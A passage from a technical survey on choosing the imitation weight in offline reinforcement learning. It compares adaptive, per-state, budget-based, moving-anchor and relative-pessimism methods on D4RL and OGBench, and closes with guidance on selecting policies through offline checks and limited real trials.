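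The chosen weights ranged from 0.2 to 20 across the benchmark. Reward scale probably accounts for part of this range, because the formula doesn't normalise the critic. The penalty per step is at most 1 in the maze tasks but up to 16 in some manipulation tasks. In a second set of experiments, with ten critics instead of two, more pessimistic targets and simpler rewards on some tasks, the chosen weights fell between 0.2 and 1. Several things changed at once, but the result is consistent with the idea that better critics and comparable rewards make the weight easier to choose.

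The weights that Chae and colleagues chose also depended on the task, and they varied more with the robot than with the demonstrator. On medium data, their method used 0.0003 for HalfCheetah and 0.1 for Hopper, which is more than 300 times larger. Going from medium to medium-expert data changed the weight by a factor of ten for HalfCheetah and three for Hopper, and didn't change it for Walker2d. Within a family of similar tasks, however, one weight often worked. On OGBench, Chae and colleagues tuned on one task in each group of five and used the same settings for the other four.

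They also looked for a way around the choice between copying bad actions and chasing the critic's errors. Their method pairs a fairly weak pull with a critic penalty that applies only where the data are thin. If $\hat\beta(a\mid s)$ is the flow clone's density at an action, the penalty on that action's value has the weight

$$\max\!\big(0,\; 1-\hat\beta(a\mid s)/\epsilon\big),$$

which is zero wherever the density is at least $\epsilon$. CQL's penalty, by contrast, also changes the values of well-recorded actions. On 50 OGBench tasks, Chae and colleagues raised the average success rate to 60%, from 44% for Flow Q-Learning, which has no critic penalty. On a 3×3 puzzle, results hardly depended on the size of the critic penalty as long as the imitation weight was at least 1. At 0.3 they became sensitive to it, so the two settings need tuning together.

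*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on data quality. It reports tests of seven settings of another flow method on three grades of HalfCheetah data. The paper's coefficient multiplies a normalised critic, and this table converts it into an imitation weight.

| Imitation weight | Medium-expert | Medium | Medium-replay |
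|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.1 | 50.1 | 44.3 |
| 20 | 98.5 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 69.7 | 65.1 | 51.1 |
| 1 | 68.2 | 66.1 | 52.1 |
| 0.2 | 56.5 | 63.6 | 51.1 |
| 0.1 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 49.1 |

The best weight was 20 for the medium-expert data and 1 for the other two datasets. Using 1 on the medium-expert data loses 30 points, while using 20 on the medium data loses 8. Copying too little did more harm here than copying too much, the reverse of the variance illustration. This may be because the critic's errors grew as the policy moved away from the expert's actions, an effect the illustration leaves out.

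If an engineer knew only that the data were one of these three grades, a weight of 10 would be the best compromise among those tested, since it loses at most 6 points on any of them. That weight wouldn't carry over to another method. ReBRAC also normalises its critic, but its best weights on the same three datasets were all 0.01 or less. The ratio of the best weight for medium-expert data to the best weight for medium data varied less between methods. It was 20 for Nguyen and colleagues' method and 10 for both ReBRAC and Chae and colleagues' method. On Walker2d, however, neither ReBRAC nor Chae and colleagues' method needed a larger weight for the better data.

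## Methods that adjust the strength or move the anchor

The best imitation weights in these tests differed by factors of ten or more between datasets, and an engineer can't find them without trying policies out. Some researchers therefore adjust the weight during training. Others move the *anchor*, meaning the policy or actions the learner is pulled toward. Still others seek a guarantee that the learner will do no worse than the demonstrator, even with a badly chosen weight.

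### Learning the weight during training

*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns TD3+BC's coefficient, $\lambda$. TD3+BC minimises $-\lambda\bar Q(\theta)+B(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\bar Q(\theta)$ is the critic's normalised average value of the policy's actions, and $B(\theta)$ is the average squared distance between those actions and the recorded ones. The imitation weight is $1/\lambda$. Training starts at the usual $\lambda=2.5$, and the algorithm adjusts it at regular intervals.

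1. It takes one ordinary training step with the current $\lambda$, which gives new parameters $\tilde\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla\big[-\lambda\bar Q(\theta)+B(\theta)\big]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. It scores the new policy with an outer loss.
3. It calculates how that loss would have changed if $\lambda$ had been slightly different, and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers the loss.

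Tan and colleagues call this a second-order update because the last step differentiates through an earlier gradient step. The outer loss adds two penalties to the TD3+BC loss. The first is the squared change in the critic's average value, $(\Delta Q)^2$. The second multiplies $(\Delta Q)^2$ by the policy's largest squared distance from a recorded action and by the largest change in that squared distance.

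The effect of TD3+BC's own loss is easy to work out. Since $\partial\tilde\theta/\partial\lambda=\eta\nabla\bar Q$, for a small step it changes $\lambda$ in proportion to

$$\nabla\bar Q\cdot\big(\lambda\nabla\bar Q-\nabla B\big).$$

This quantity is positive while the policy can still move toward higher critic values faster than the cloning term holds it back, so $\lambda$ rises and imitation weakens. It is zero once the two effects balance. The penalties lower $\lambda$ when a step raises the critic's values sharply or takes the policy much further from the data.

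Tan and colleagues used one configuration for all 39 D4RL datasets they tested. To check whether the adjustment itself mattered, they also ran TD3+BC with the same improved critic and three simpler choices of $\lambda$: fixed at 2.5, fixed at the final value from their method on the same data, and changing linearly from the first to the second.

| Datasets | Fixed at 2.5 | Fixed at final value | Straight line | Adaptive |
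|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 from running robots | 70.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| 3 from a ball in a maze | 61.9 | 133.2 | 103.3 | 147.2 |
| 6 from an ant in a maze | 28.7 | 64.1 | 56.3 | 74.5 |
| 12 from a robot hand | 49.9 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 55.7 |
| All 39 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 77.9 |

Fixing $\lambda$ at its final value captured about 70% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from finding a better value and the rest from how $\lambda$ changed during training. ReBRAC, with weights tuned for each dataset, averages about 75 on the same 39 datasets. The adaptive method averages higher only because of the three ball mazes, and ReBRAC is about one point ahead on the other 36 datasets. The adaptive method is still useful when tuning isn't possible, since it comes that close without tuning for each dataset.

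The learned weights also followed the quality of the data. On all three running robots, imitation was strongest on expert data and progressively weaker on medium-expert, medium and medium-replay data. The weights that Tarasov and colleagues found by search were much less regular. Either that irregularity was mostly noise, or the adaptive method responds to something only partly related to the best weight.

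The outer loss contains the critic's estimates and the distance from recorded actions. It doesn't compare the demonstrator's returns with anything else, so the method doesn't measure the demonstrator's quality directly. The ordering may arise because the critic's estimates peak near the recorded actions on expert data, so the two terms soon balance. A narrow dataset from a poor demonstrator might produce the same balance if the critic gave untried actions low values. The robot-hand results fit either explanation. On those tasks $\lambda$ settled near 0.1, an imitation weight of 10, which Tan and colleagues attribute to narrow expert data. In the mazes $\lambda$ rose above 10.

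The method depends heavily on its critic. With TD3+BC's original critic, which has one layer fewer and no layer normalisation, the estimates often became so inflated while $\lambda$ was changing that training failed. The engineer also has to choose new settings, including the starting value of $\lambda$, its learning rate and how often to update it. Starting at 0.1 or 10 gave worse results than starting at 2.5, and the best learning rate varied between groups of tasks. These settings may carry over better than a fixed weight does, but Tan and colleagues chose them on the same benchmark.

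They also prove that a step can't lower the policy's true return if $\Delta Q$ is at least

$$\kappa\Big(3c^2+3c\sqrt{c^2+\Delta B}+\Delta B\Big),$$

where $c$ is the policy's largest distance from the demonstrator, $\Delta B$ is the largest change in the squared distance and $\kappa$ is an unknown constant. Even for a tiny step, with $\Delta B$ close to zero, the critic's value would have to rise by about $6\kappa c^2$. The outer loss leaves out this fixed amount and sets the unknown constant to 1, so minimising it doesn't ensure that the condition holds. The proof also takes $Q$ to be the policy's true value, which is what an offline learner lacks.

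### A separate weight for each state

A single weight is a poor fit for a demonstrator who is skilled in some situations and weak in others. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, train a small network that gives each state $s$ its own imitation weight $w(s)$. In the version for TD3+BC, the network minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(n^2\delta^2-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big)\,w(s)\Big],$$

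where $\delta=0.1$ is the size of the exploration noise in the original online algorithm and $n$ sets how far the policy may go. Suppose the policy's action is 0.2 away from the recorded one. With $n=1$ the bracket is $0.01-0.04=-0.03$, so the loss falls as the weight rises, and imitation strengthens in that state. With $n=3$ the bracket is $0.05$ and imitation weakens. Training starts at $n=1$ and slowly raises it, usually to 3, but stops once the policy is within the allowed distance on average.

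This rule alone would hold the policy to bad actions as firmly as to good ones, so Luo and colleagues apply it only to selected data. On datasets with little variation in quality, they select the episodes whose return exceeds a threshold and drop the cloning term for all other records. On replay data, the best episodes cover too few of the states, and selecting by return made results worse and less stable, so they instead train IQL's critic first and then select the actions with a positive advantage.

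On 12 datasets from running robots, the changes raised TD3+BC's average score from 83.4 to 93.1 and CQL's from 85.9 to 94.9. The gains were largest on weaker data. TD3+BC rose from 58.7 to 101.6 on Hopper's medium data but hardly changed on any robot's expert data. Some of the improvement may come from layer normalisation, which Luo and colleagues added to their own critics while keeping the official settings for the baselines. But in a separate comparison, state-dependent weights did better than a fixed weight applied to the selected data.

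The information about quality comes from the selection step, and much of it from the researchers, who set the return threshold by hand for each dataset. With TD3+BC, they used 5,200 for HalfCheetah's medium data and 10,500 for its expert data. They also stopped $n$ at 1.5 on expert data "to better mimic high-quality actions". An engineer who didn't know the data's quality couldn't copy that last choice. The engineer could more easily set a threshold from the spread of returns, although that spread can't reveal a consistently mediocre demonstrator.

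### A budget for distance

In *DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026), the engineer sets a budget for how far the policy may move from the cloned actions, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight $\alpha$ to match. A flow policy trained only to clone the data outputs an action, and a small second network adds a correction $\Delta$ meant to raise the critic's value. The penalty on the correction is $\alpha\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in an action. After each update, $\alpha$ rises if the average of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d$ is above the budget and falls if it is below. A budget of 0.01, for example, allows a typical correction of 0.1 per coordinate.

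A budget is easier to interpret than a weight because it is in units of action, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change its meaning. But it reacts to the critic in a way that can suit a bad critic and not a bad demonstrator. Suppose the critic's estimate peaks at a distance $D$ from the proposed action and falls off as $k$ times the squared distance. A penalty of weight $\alpha$ then gives a correction of $kD/(k+\alpha)$, so to hold the correction at 0.1 the weight must be

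$$\alpha=k\Big(\frac{D}{0.1}-1\Big).$$

If the peak is 0.2 away, $\alpha$ is $k$, and if it is 1 away, $\alpha$ is $9k$. The policy therefore imitates more strongly as the critic's peak gets farther away. This helps when the distant peak is an error, but does harm when the demonstrator really was far from the best action. Luo and colleagues' weights also rise wherever the policy is far from the selected actions. Tan and colleagues' main loss term instead weakens imitation when the critic's estimates show room for improvement. It treats a large disagreement between critic and demonstrator as a likely flaw in the demonstration, while the other two methods treat it as a likely critic error.

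On OGBench, Mu and Zhang improved on Flow Q-Learning in tasks that need small, precise corrections. Success rose from 29% to 40% with two cubes and from 30% to 43% on the 3×3 puzzle, but fell from 58% to 48% for the humanoid in a medium maze and from 17% to 11% on the 4×4 puzzle. On one two-cube task, switching off the method's correction in the trained policy reduced success from 62% to 10%.

Those comparisons change the policy's design as well as its penalty, so they don't show how much the adaptive weight contributed. Mu and Zhang also compared fixed and adaptive penalties directly, but they warn that their code squared the fixed coefficient. A listed weight of 10 was actually 100, and a listed 0.1 was 0.01, so the comparison is a poor guide to how any particular fixed weight would perform. They also say that the engineer still has to choose the budget, and that a local correction can't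 reliably recover good behaviour far from anything the demonstrator did.

### Replacing the anchor

If the demonstrator is poor, the learner could imitate something better. Hu and colleagues tested this by cloning the top, middle and bottom 5% of episodes in four D4RL datasets. For each clone, they then trained a policy to maximise the critic's value estimate while staying near that clone. The policy anchored to the top clone did better than the one anchored to the bottom clone on all four datasets. Every trained policy was at least about as good as its anchor, so a better anchor gives both a better starting point and a better limit.

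Their *iteratively refined* regularisation looks for such an anchor automatically. It begins with the demonstrator, $\pi_0=\beta$, and repeats two steps. It estimates the current policy's values, then finds the next policy by solving

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the imitation weight. Each policy becomes the anchor for the next. In the earlier example, action B was worth 0.3 more than action A but the demonstrator chose it only 10% of the time, and one round with a weight of 1 raises its share to just 13%. If the values stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.3}$, so B's share reaches 69% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty. Ten rounds at a weight of 1 give the same policy as one round at a weight of 0.1. An action the demonstrator never took still has a probability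 of zero, however many rounds follow.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Hu and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best policy that uses only recorded actions. For a suitable $\tau$, the remaining loss after $t$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{t}}.$$

The demonstrator's skill affects this bound only through which actions it recorded, so a poor demonstrator who occasionally tried every action would be no obstacle. In two small grid worlds, the method reached the best policy with several values of $\tau$. But the theorem assumes that the exact value of every intermediate policy is known, and an offline learner has to estimate these values.

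With neural networks, the plain version often became unstable. Hu and colleagues suggest that each round's few training steps leave the policy slightly wrong, and that these errors build up as each policy becomes the next anchor. Their final objective therefore restores the recorded data as an anchor alongside the policy's own recent version, with a second setting $\lambda$ dividing the pull between them. In a further variant, they train two policies and anchor to whichever has the higher estimated value. The approach beat earlier methods on most D4RL tasks. With two policies, however, the critic's estimates determine the anchor, so an overrated policy can pull the other toward its mistakes.

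Proximal action replacement, the 2026 method from the paper that used the toy problem with recorded actions around $[2,2]$, makes a similar change one action at a time. During training, it gradually replaces recorded actions that have low estimated values with higher-valued ones from the policy, so the cloning term stops pulling the policy toward the worst records. The toy problem shows why moving an anchor can help. With a fixed anchor and a weight of 1, each coordinate of the policy's action stops at 1, halfway between the recorded actions and the best action at 0. If the anchor then moves to the policy's action each time it stops, each coordinate falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

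The critic in that problem is exactly right, but if the recorded actions were the good ones and the critic's peak at $[0,0]$ were an error, the same four steps would take the policy almost all the way to the wrong action. After four steps at a weight of 1, the demonstrator's share in the final action is only $1/16$, the same as after a single step at a weight of $1/15$. With a moving anchor, the overall imitation can therefore be very weak even when the weight at each step looks cautious.

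### Several short steps instead of one

That equivalence between several steps and one weaker step holds only in simple cases. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example in which the critic's estimate falls off twice as steeply in the second coordinate. Starting from $(1,1)$, with the best action at $(0,0)$, two steps of size 1 end at $(1/4,1/9)$. A single step must have size 3 to reach $1/4$ in the first coordinate, but it then ends at $1/7$ in the second. No single weight gives the two-step result, so the number of steps is a separate choice from the weight.

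*Multi-step proximal improvement* trains a chain of policies. The first is a TD3+BC policy anchored to the recorded actions, and each later policy is anchored to the one before it. The robot uses the last policy. The engineer chooses a total *horizon* $T$ and a number of steps $K$, and each step has size $T/K$. With one step, the method is ordinary TD3+BC with an imitation weight of $1/(2T)$. With four steps, each policy's imitation weight is four times as large.

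Choi and colleagues compared horizons of one to four steps on the medium, medium-replay and expert datasets for each of the three running robots. This table groups the horizons by the weight a single step would have.

| Horizon | Single-step weight | TD3+BC | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.33 to 10 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Medium | 0.05 to 0.2 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
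| Long | 0.0125 to 0.04 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

Over medium horizons, the four-step chain averaged 79.9 and TD3+BC averaged 41.9. The longer chain works well over a wider range of settings, which matters to someone guessing the weight. But the gap overstates the chain's advantage when both methods are well tuned, because TD3+BC did best at a weight of 0.33, outside the medium range. When Choi and colleagues chose each method's horizon on two of the robots and tested it on the third, four steps averaged 78.4 and one step averaged 74.8. Four steps scored 17.1 points higher than one step on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

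The benefit may come from stronger imitation rather than from moving the anchor. Over medium horizons, the first policy in the four-step chain averaged 70.4, 28.5 points above TD3+BC at the same total horizon. That policy is anchored to the recorded actions and differs from TD3+BC mainly in having four times the imitation weight. It also supplies the actions in the critic's targets, so stronger imitation keeps those targets closer to the data. The three later policies added about 9 points on average, with an uncertainty range from −5 to 24.

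A more direct control kept four policies and the same step size, but anchored the last three to the first policy instead of to their predecessors. Compared with this control, moving the anchor each time changed the average score by −0.73 points, with an uncertainty range from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect on individual datasets ranged from 24.9 points better on Hopper's medium data to 32.8 points worse on HalfCheetah's expert data. These extremes fit the idea that moving away from a mediocre demonstrator helps and moving away from an expert hurts, but they are only two of the nine datasets.

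Other expert datasets show the same danger. In a version with weighted cloning and an IQL critic, Choi and colleagues found that single-step policies remained strong on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah at a horizon of 1.5, while longer chains collapsed. They conclude that adding steps doesn't by itself identify a reliable horizon. The method can't detect when the first policy is already good and later steps should stop, so the engineer has to choose $T$ and $K$ instead of one weight.

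### A guarantee relative to the demonstrator

The methods so far can all end up worse than the data if the critic is inaccurate. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC, which is designed to rule this out under stated conditions. ATAC uses *relative pessimism*, which means it scores a policy by its advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable critic that still fits the data reasonably well. It did well in the tests with false rewards.

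For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate critic $f$, let

$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]$$

be the policy's average advantage over the recorded actions, where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the policy's actions. Let $\mathcal E(\pi,f)\ge0$ be the average squared gap between the critic and its own target, which is zero for the true value function $Q^\pi$. ATAC then solves a game in which the critic moves second:

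$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,f_\pi),\qquad f_\pi=\arg\min_f\big[\mathcal L(\pi,f)+b\,\mathcal E(\pi,f)\big].$$

The setting $b\ge0$ controls how well the critic must fit the rewards.

Suppose a demonstrator takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the data are consistent with values between 0.45 and 0.55 for A and between 0.7 and 0.9 for B. Always choosing B has a worst-case advantage over the demonstrator of $0.9\times(0.7-0.55)=0.135$, so the learner switches to B. If B's value could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case would be $0.9\times(0-0.55)=-0.495$. The learner would then copy the demonstrator instead, because copying has an advantage of zero whatever the true values are.

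The guarantee follows in a few steps. By a standard identity, the true improvement over the demonstrator is $J(\hat\pi)-J(\beta)=\mathcal L(\hat\pi,Q^{\hat\pi})/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\mathcal E$ is zero for the true value function, and $f_{\hat\pi}$ is the critic that minimises the combined loss,

$$\mathcal L(\hat\pi,Q^{\hat\pi})\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\hat\pi,f_{\hat\pi})+b\,\mathcal E(\hat\pi,f_{\hat\pi})\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\hat\pi,f_{\hat\pi})\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\beta,f_\beta)=0.$$

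The last inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the game and the demonstrator was one of the options. The argument doesn't depend on the value of $b$, so in this ideal case a badly chosen $b$ can lose the learner some improvement but can't make it worse than the demonstrator. At $b=0$ the critic need not fit the rewards, and the safest policy is to copy the demonstrator. Larger values give the rewards more influence, so $b$ acts like an inverse imitation weight.

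The proof requires the set of policies to include the demonstrator, which rules out a learner that can represent only one way around the earlier obstacle. The set of critics must include the true value function of the learned policy. The algorithm must also solve the game, although in practice it trains two neural networks against each other and may not find the solution. With limited data, the estimate of $\mathcal E$ for the true value function will also be slightly off. If it is too high by $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by up to $b\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so a very large $b$ isn't safe.

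ATAC doesn't try to infer whether the demonstrator was good, because its guarantee is relative to whatever the demonstrator achieved. This makes it attractive when the demonstrator is a system already in use with acceptable results. The guarantee is weak when the demonstrator is poor. In the earlier example with poor but broad data, copying earned 0.48 and the best action earned 0.80, and a learner that stayed at 0.48 would satisfy the guarantee. On Hopper's random data, with the true rewards and all the records, ATAC kept the robot upright more than three times as long as the demonstrator had, but the robot still fell in the first tenth of the episode. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also prove that ATAC can compete with any policy the data cover well. This stronger result requires more assumptions about the critic and a suitable $b$, which brings back part of the tuning problem.

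An earlier method by Blondé and colleagues is designed for data of any quality but offers no such floor. It is a modular method built on weighted cloning, and it lets the engineer choose separately which actions the critic's target evaluates and which actions the policy learns from. Most methods make these two choices together. Each can use the demonstrator's actions, the learner's own, or a selection based on the critic. They studied nine such ways of proposing actions and found combinations that improved results at one end of the quality range without harming them at the other. The method doesn't estimate quality or adapt during training, so the engineer has to choose a combination instead of a weight. When the data's quality is unknown, the sensible choice is a combination that never did badly in their tests, even if another did better on expert or random data.

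## Testing the setting and loosening it when new data arrive

An engineer who has trained policies at several imitation weights must decide which one to use. The critic already scores each policy's actions, but it is likely to overrate them, because training moved every policy toward actions the critic scored highly, including those it scored highly by mistake.

The critic overestimates returns more as imitation weakens. Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026), in *GoldenStart*, measured this in a toy task where only actions in six crescent-shaped regions earn a reward. The critic's predictions exceeded the true return by 0.4 at an imitation weight of 100, 1.1 at a weight of 10, 7.0 at a weight of 1 and 10.0 with no imitation. The policy trained at a weight of 100 earned 9.3, so the critic predicted about 9.7. With no imitation the critic must have predicted at least 10, because no action earns less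 than zero. An engineer choosing between these two settings by predicted return would therefore have picked no imitation.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a controller that holds buses at stops, still chooses hyperparameter settings by comparing the critic's average value at the end of training.

One alternative is *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a fresh critic for each finished policy. The policy was not trained to exploit the new critic's errors, but the critic learns from the same records and must still score untried actions. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 16 D4RL datasets, with 16 candidate policies for each. Scores ran from 0, for random behaviour, to 100, for the best result that any candidate could reach with further practice. The candidate with the highest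 estimate averaged 31.0, while the best candidate averaged 79.0. The candidates differed in learning method, batch size and learning rate, so the result may not apply exactly to a choice between imitation weights.

### Checks that need no new trials

The simplest check is to watch the critic's values during training, as Kumar and Hong did when they tuned CQL. In the nut task no return can exceed 1, so a value of 1.5 is wrong. Values that keep rising after the policy's actions have stopped changing are also suspect. This check misses any error that stays within the possible range.

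The engineer can also hold back some episodes and measure how closely the critic matches its own targets on them, but those targets may be wrong. In the earlier example, the critic gave an untried drop a value of 1.5 and the action before it a value of 1.485. The second value is exactly what the first implies, so the measured error is zero, although the true value is about 0.79.

The engineer can compare the policy's actions with the recorded ones on the same held-out episodes. For a clone, the difference between them is the held-out cloning loss. If this is much larger than the loss on the training data, the clone has memorised individual actions. A low loss shows only that the clone predicts the demonstrator well, and a policy that improves on a poor demonstrator will score worse on this measure.

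Critics with different random starting points tend to disagree about actions the data don't cover, so wide disagreement is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence because, if the critics all learn from a shared target, an inflated value in that target affects them all.

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) compared three of these measures with picking a policy at random. The measures were the value of the starting states under a freshly fitted critic, the critic's error on its targets, and the distance from recorded actions. The tasks included running an industrial plant and managing a city's energy use. No measure was best throughout. Distance from recorded actions often did reasonably well, but random picking was competitive and sometimes best, especially when only a few policies could go on to a real test. Choosing by distance always favours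 the policy closest to the demonstrator, so an engineer can't use it to detect that the pull towards the data is too strong. Its results here suggest that many of the candidates had strayed too far from the demonstrator.

Another option is to test settings in a learned simulator. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses the nearest recorded examples to predict what an action will do, and tests settings inside that model for agents that will later learn online. This avoids relying on the critic, but the model has the same gaps in its data. If nobody dropped the nut from a height, the model has to predict the result of a drop from gentler movements.

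Given these blind spots, the checks are more useful for rejecting policies than for ranking the ones that pass.

### Symptoms of a wrong weight

Real trials make a wrong imitation weight easier to recognise. The return stays at the demonstrator's level if the weight is too high, and the predicted value rises while the real return falls if the weight is too low.

In Zhang and colleagues' toy task, imitating the data too strongly or too weakly hurt performance. They ran Flow Q-Learning, which keeps its policy close to a flow model trained to imitate the data, at several imitation weights. At a weight of 100, it did only slightly better than a version with no critic, because worthless actions separate the rewarding regions and the high weight kept the policy from jumping to a better one. At a weight of 1, the return dropped sharply because the policy aimed at points between the tips of the crescents,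 where the critic predicted rewards that didn't exist, and with no imitation the return was zero.

Changing the weight works poorly in a task like this, because the critic's errors dominate before the policy is free to move away from the clone. GoldenStart changes the anchor instead. It generates several actions from the clone, finds the one the critic rates highest, and trains a second network to reproduce the random noise that led to it. The policy then stays close to good actions the clone already produces. At a weight of 100, this raised the return from 7.0 to 9.3.

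| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Return stays at the demonstrator's average, though some recorded episodes from similar starts did much better | Too much imitation | Lower the weight to about a third, or clone only the better episodes |
| Predicted value rises while real return falls | Too little imitation | Go back to the last weight at which the two roughly agreed, and improve the critic |
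| A slightly lower weight turns the first symptom into the second | A poor anchor or critic | Change the anchor, or use a policy that can represent several ways of acting |
| Good actions in recorded states, but failure in new ones | Thin coverage | Collect data in the new states |

Matching the demonstrator's return isn't always a fault, because the demonstrator may already be optimal or the critic may have too little data to guide an improvement. The first row therefore also includes a check for recorded episodes that did much better.

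### How many policies the engineer can try

A few real trials can be more useful than any offline estimate. Bozkurt and colleagues also divided 160,000 steps of interaction equally among their 16 candidates, about ten full episodes each, and chose the candidate with the highest measured return. The chosen candidate's average score was 78.5, close to the best candidate's 79.0.

Many engineers can't run 16 policies on a real machine, so a fair comparison of methods has to state how many trials each one gets. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov proposed *expected online performance* for this, the average result of trying $b$ randomly chosen settings and keeping the best. If $N$ trained policies have real scores $V_1 \le V_2 \le \dots \le V_N$, the estimate is

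$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\Big(\frac{i}{N}\Big)^b - \Big(\frac{i-1}{N}\Big)^b\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that $V_i$ is the best of $b$ random picks, with repeats allowed. (The formula as printed in the paper has a stray factor of $1/N$.)

Suppose a method's four settings score 20, 40, 60 and 80, while a clone scores 55 whatever its settings. One trial of a random setting averages 50, so the clone is the better choice. The better of two independent random trials averages 62.5, which beats the clone. A small budget of trials therefore favours a method whose results vary little, even if its best result is unimpressive.

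Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found this pattern in published results for the one-legged hopper. With one trial, cloning and CQL were practically tied, averaging 1,794 and 1,773. Cloning reached its best score of 2,179 after three trials and stayed ahead until at least the fifth. With 30 trials, CQL reached 2,832, so a paper that reported only the best setting would have shown CQL far ahead.

Tarasov and colleagues used this measure in 2023 when they compared random settings, as described earlier. With one trial on the running robots, ReBRAC averaged 62.0 and TD3+BC averaged 49.8. ReBRAC took about ten trials to come close to its best level. The table adds two other groups of tasks and compares ReBRAC with IQL.

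| Tasks | Method | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Running robots | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Ant in a maze | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| Ant in a maze | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
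| Robot hand | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

The safest default depends on the type of task as well as how many settings you can try. IQL is a robust default for the robot hand, where trying ten settings instead of one raises its score by only one point. In the mazes, one random setting of ReBRAC scores higher than the best of ten IQL settings.

The measure depends only on the best policy, not on what happens during the other trials. In the example with four settings, the worse of two picks averages 37.5. Running that policy may be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road or in a hospital. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their measure is of limited use where failures have serious consequences.

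### Loosening in steps

An engineer who picks settings at random also makes no use of knowing that a strong pull toward the data should give roughly the demonstrator's results. A cautious search can start with a strong pull. The following procedure is drawn from the evidence so far and is not a published method.

1. Train a clone, then train policies at a series of weights, each about a third of the one before. Make the first weight large enough that the policy barely differs from the clone.
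2. Reject any policy whose predicted values exceed the highest possible return, or whose actions divide the critics widely.
3. Test the clone, then the remaining policies from the strongest pull to the weakest, with the same number of episodes for each.
4. Stop when the measured return falls clearly below the best so far, when the critic's prediction moves well above the measured return, or when the trial budget runs out.
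5. Use the policy with the best measured return, and keep the clone or the existing system as a fallback.

Nguyen and colleagues' HalfCheetah results for seven weights give a rough idea of how this would work. An engineer would start with the strongest imitation and weaken it until the score first fell. On medium-expert data, the score peaked at the second-strongest setting, so the engineer would keep that weight after three trials and never run the weakest, which scored less than half as much. On medium and medium-replay data, the scores rose for five trials and fell at the sixth. In all three cases, the engineer would keep the best of the seven weights.

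Real tests are noisier than these averages. If a policy succeeds about half the time, estimating its success rate from 25 episodes gives a standard error of 10 percentage points, and using 100 episodes reduces it to 5. With 25 episodes, an engineer could easily mistake random variation for a drop in the success rate.

A small change in the weight can also change behaviour a lot. In Doo and colleagues' humanoid maze, doubling the weight ruined performance. This result also shows that a high weight doesn't always match the demonstrator's performance, so it is worth testing the clone before relying on it as a fallback.

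The procedure can carry a guarantee if the engineer replaces the old system only when the evidence is strong. Suppose the engineer decides in advance to test $K$ policies for $n$ episodes each, all returns lie between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator's average return is known. The engineer adopts a policy only if its measured average beats the demonstrator's by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

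Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays by chance, then limits the probability of adopting any policy worse than the demonstrator to at most $\delta$. With six policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the required margin is 15 percentage points at 100 episodes per policy and 8 points at 400. Stopping early doesn't weaken the bound.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the critic, but it assumes that the tests resemble later use, and it doesn't cover harm during the tests. A method based on relative pessimism, such as ATAC, offers some protection then, because in the ideal case it does no worse than the demonstrator. If even one bad trial is unacceptable, as with a treatment policy, the engineer has only the method's conditional guarantee and the offline checks, so the sensible choice is to stay close to a demonstrator with acceptable results.

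### When the learner can act

Trials also produce new records. If the learner can train on them, they correct the critic where it most needs it, because the policy tries the actions that the critic overrates.

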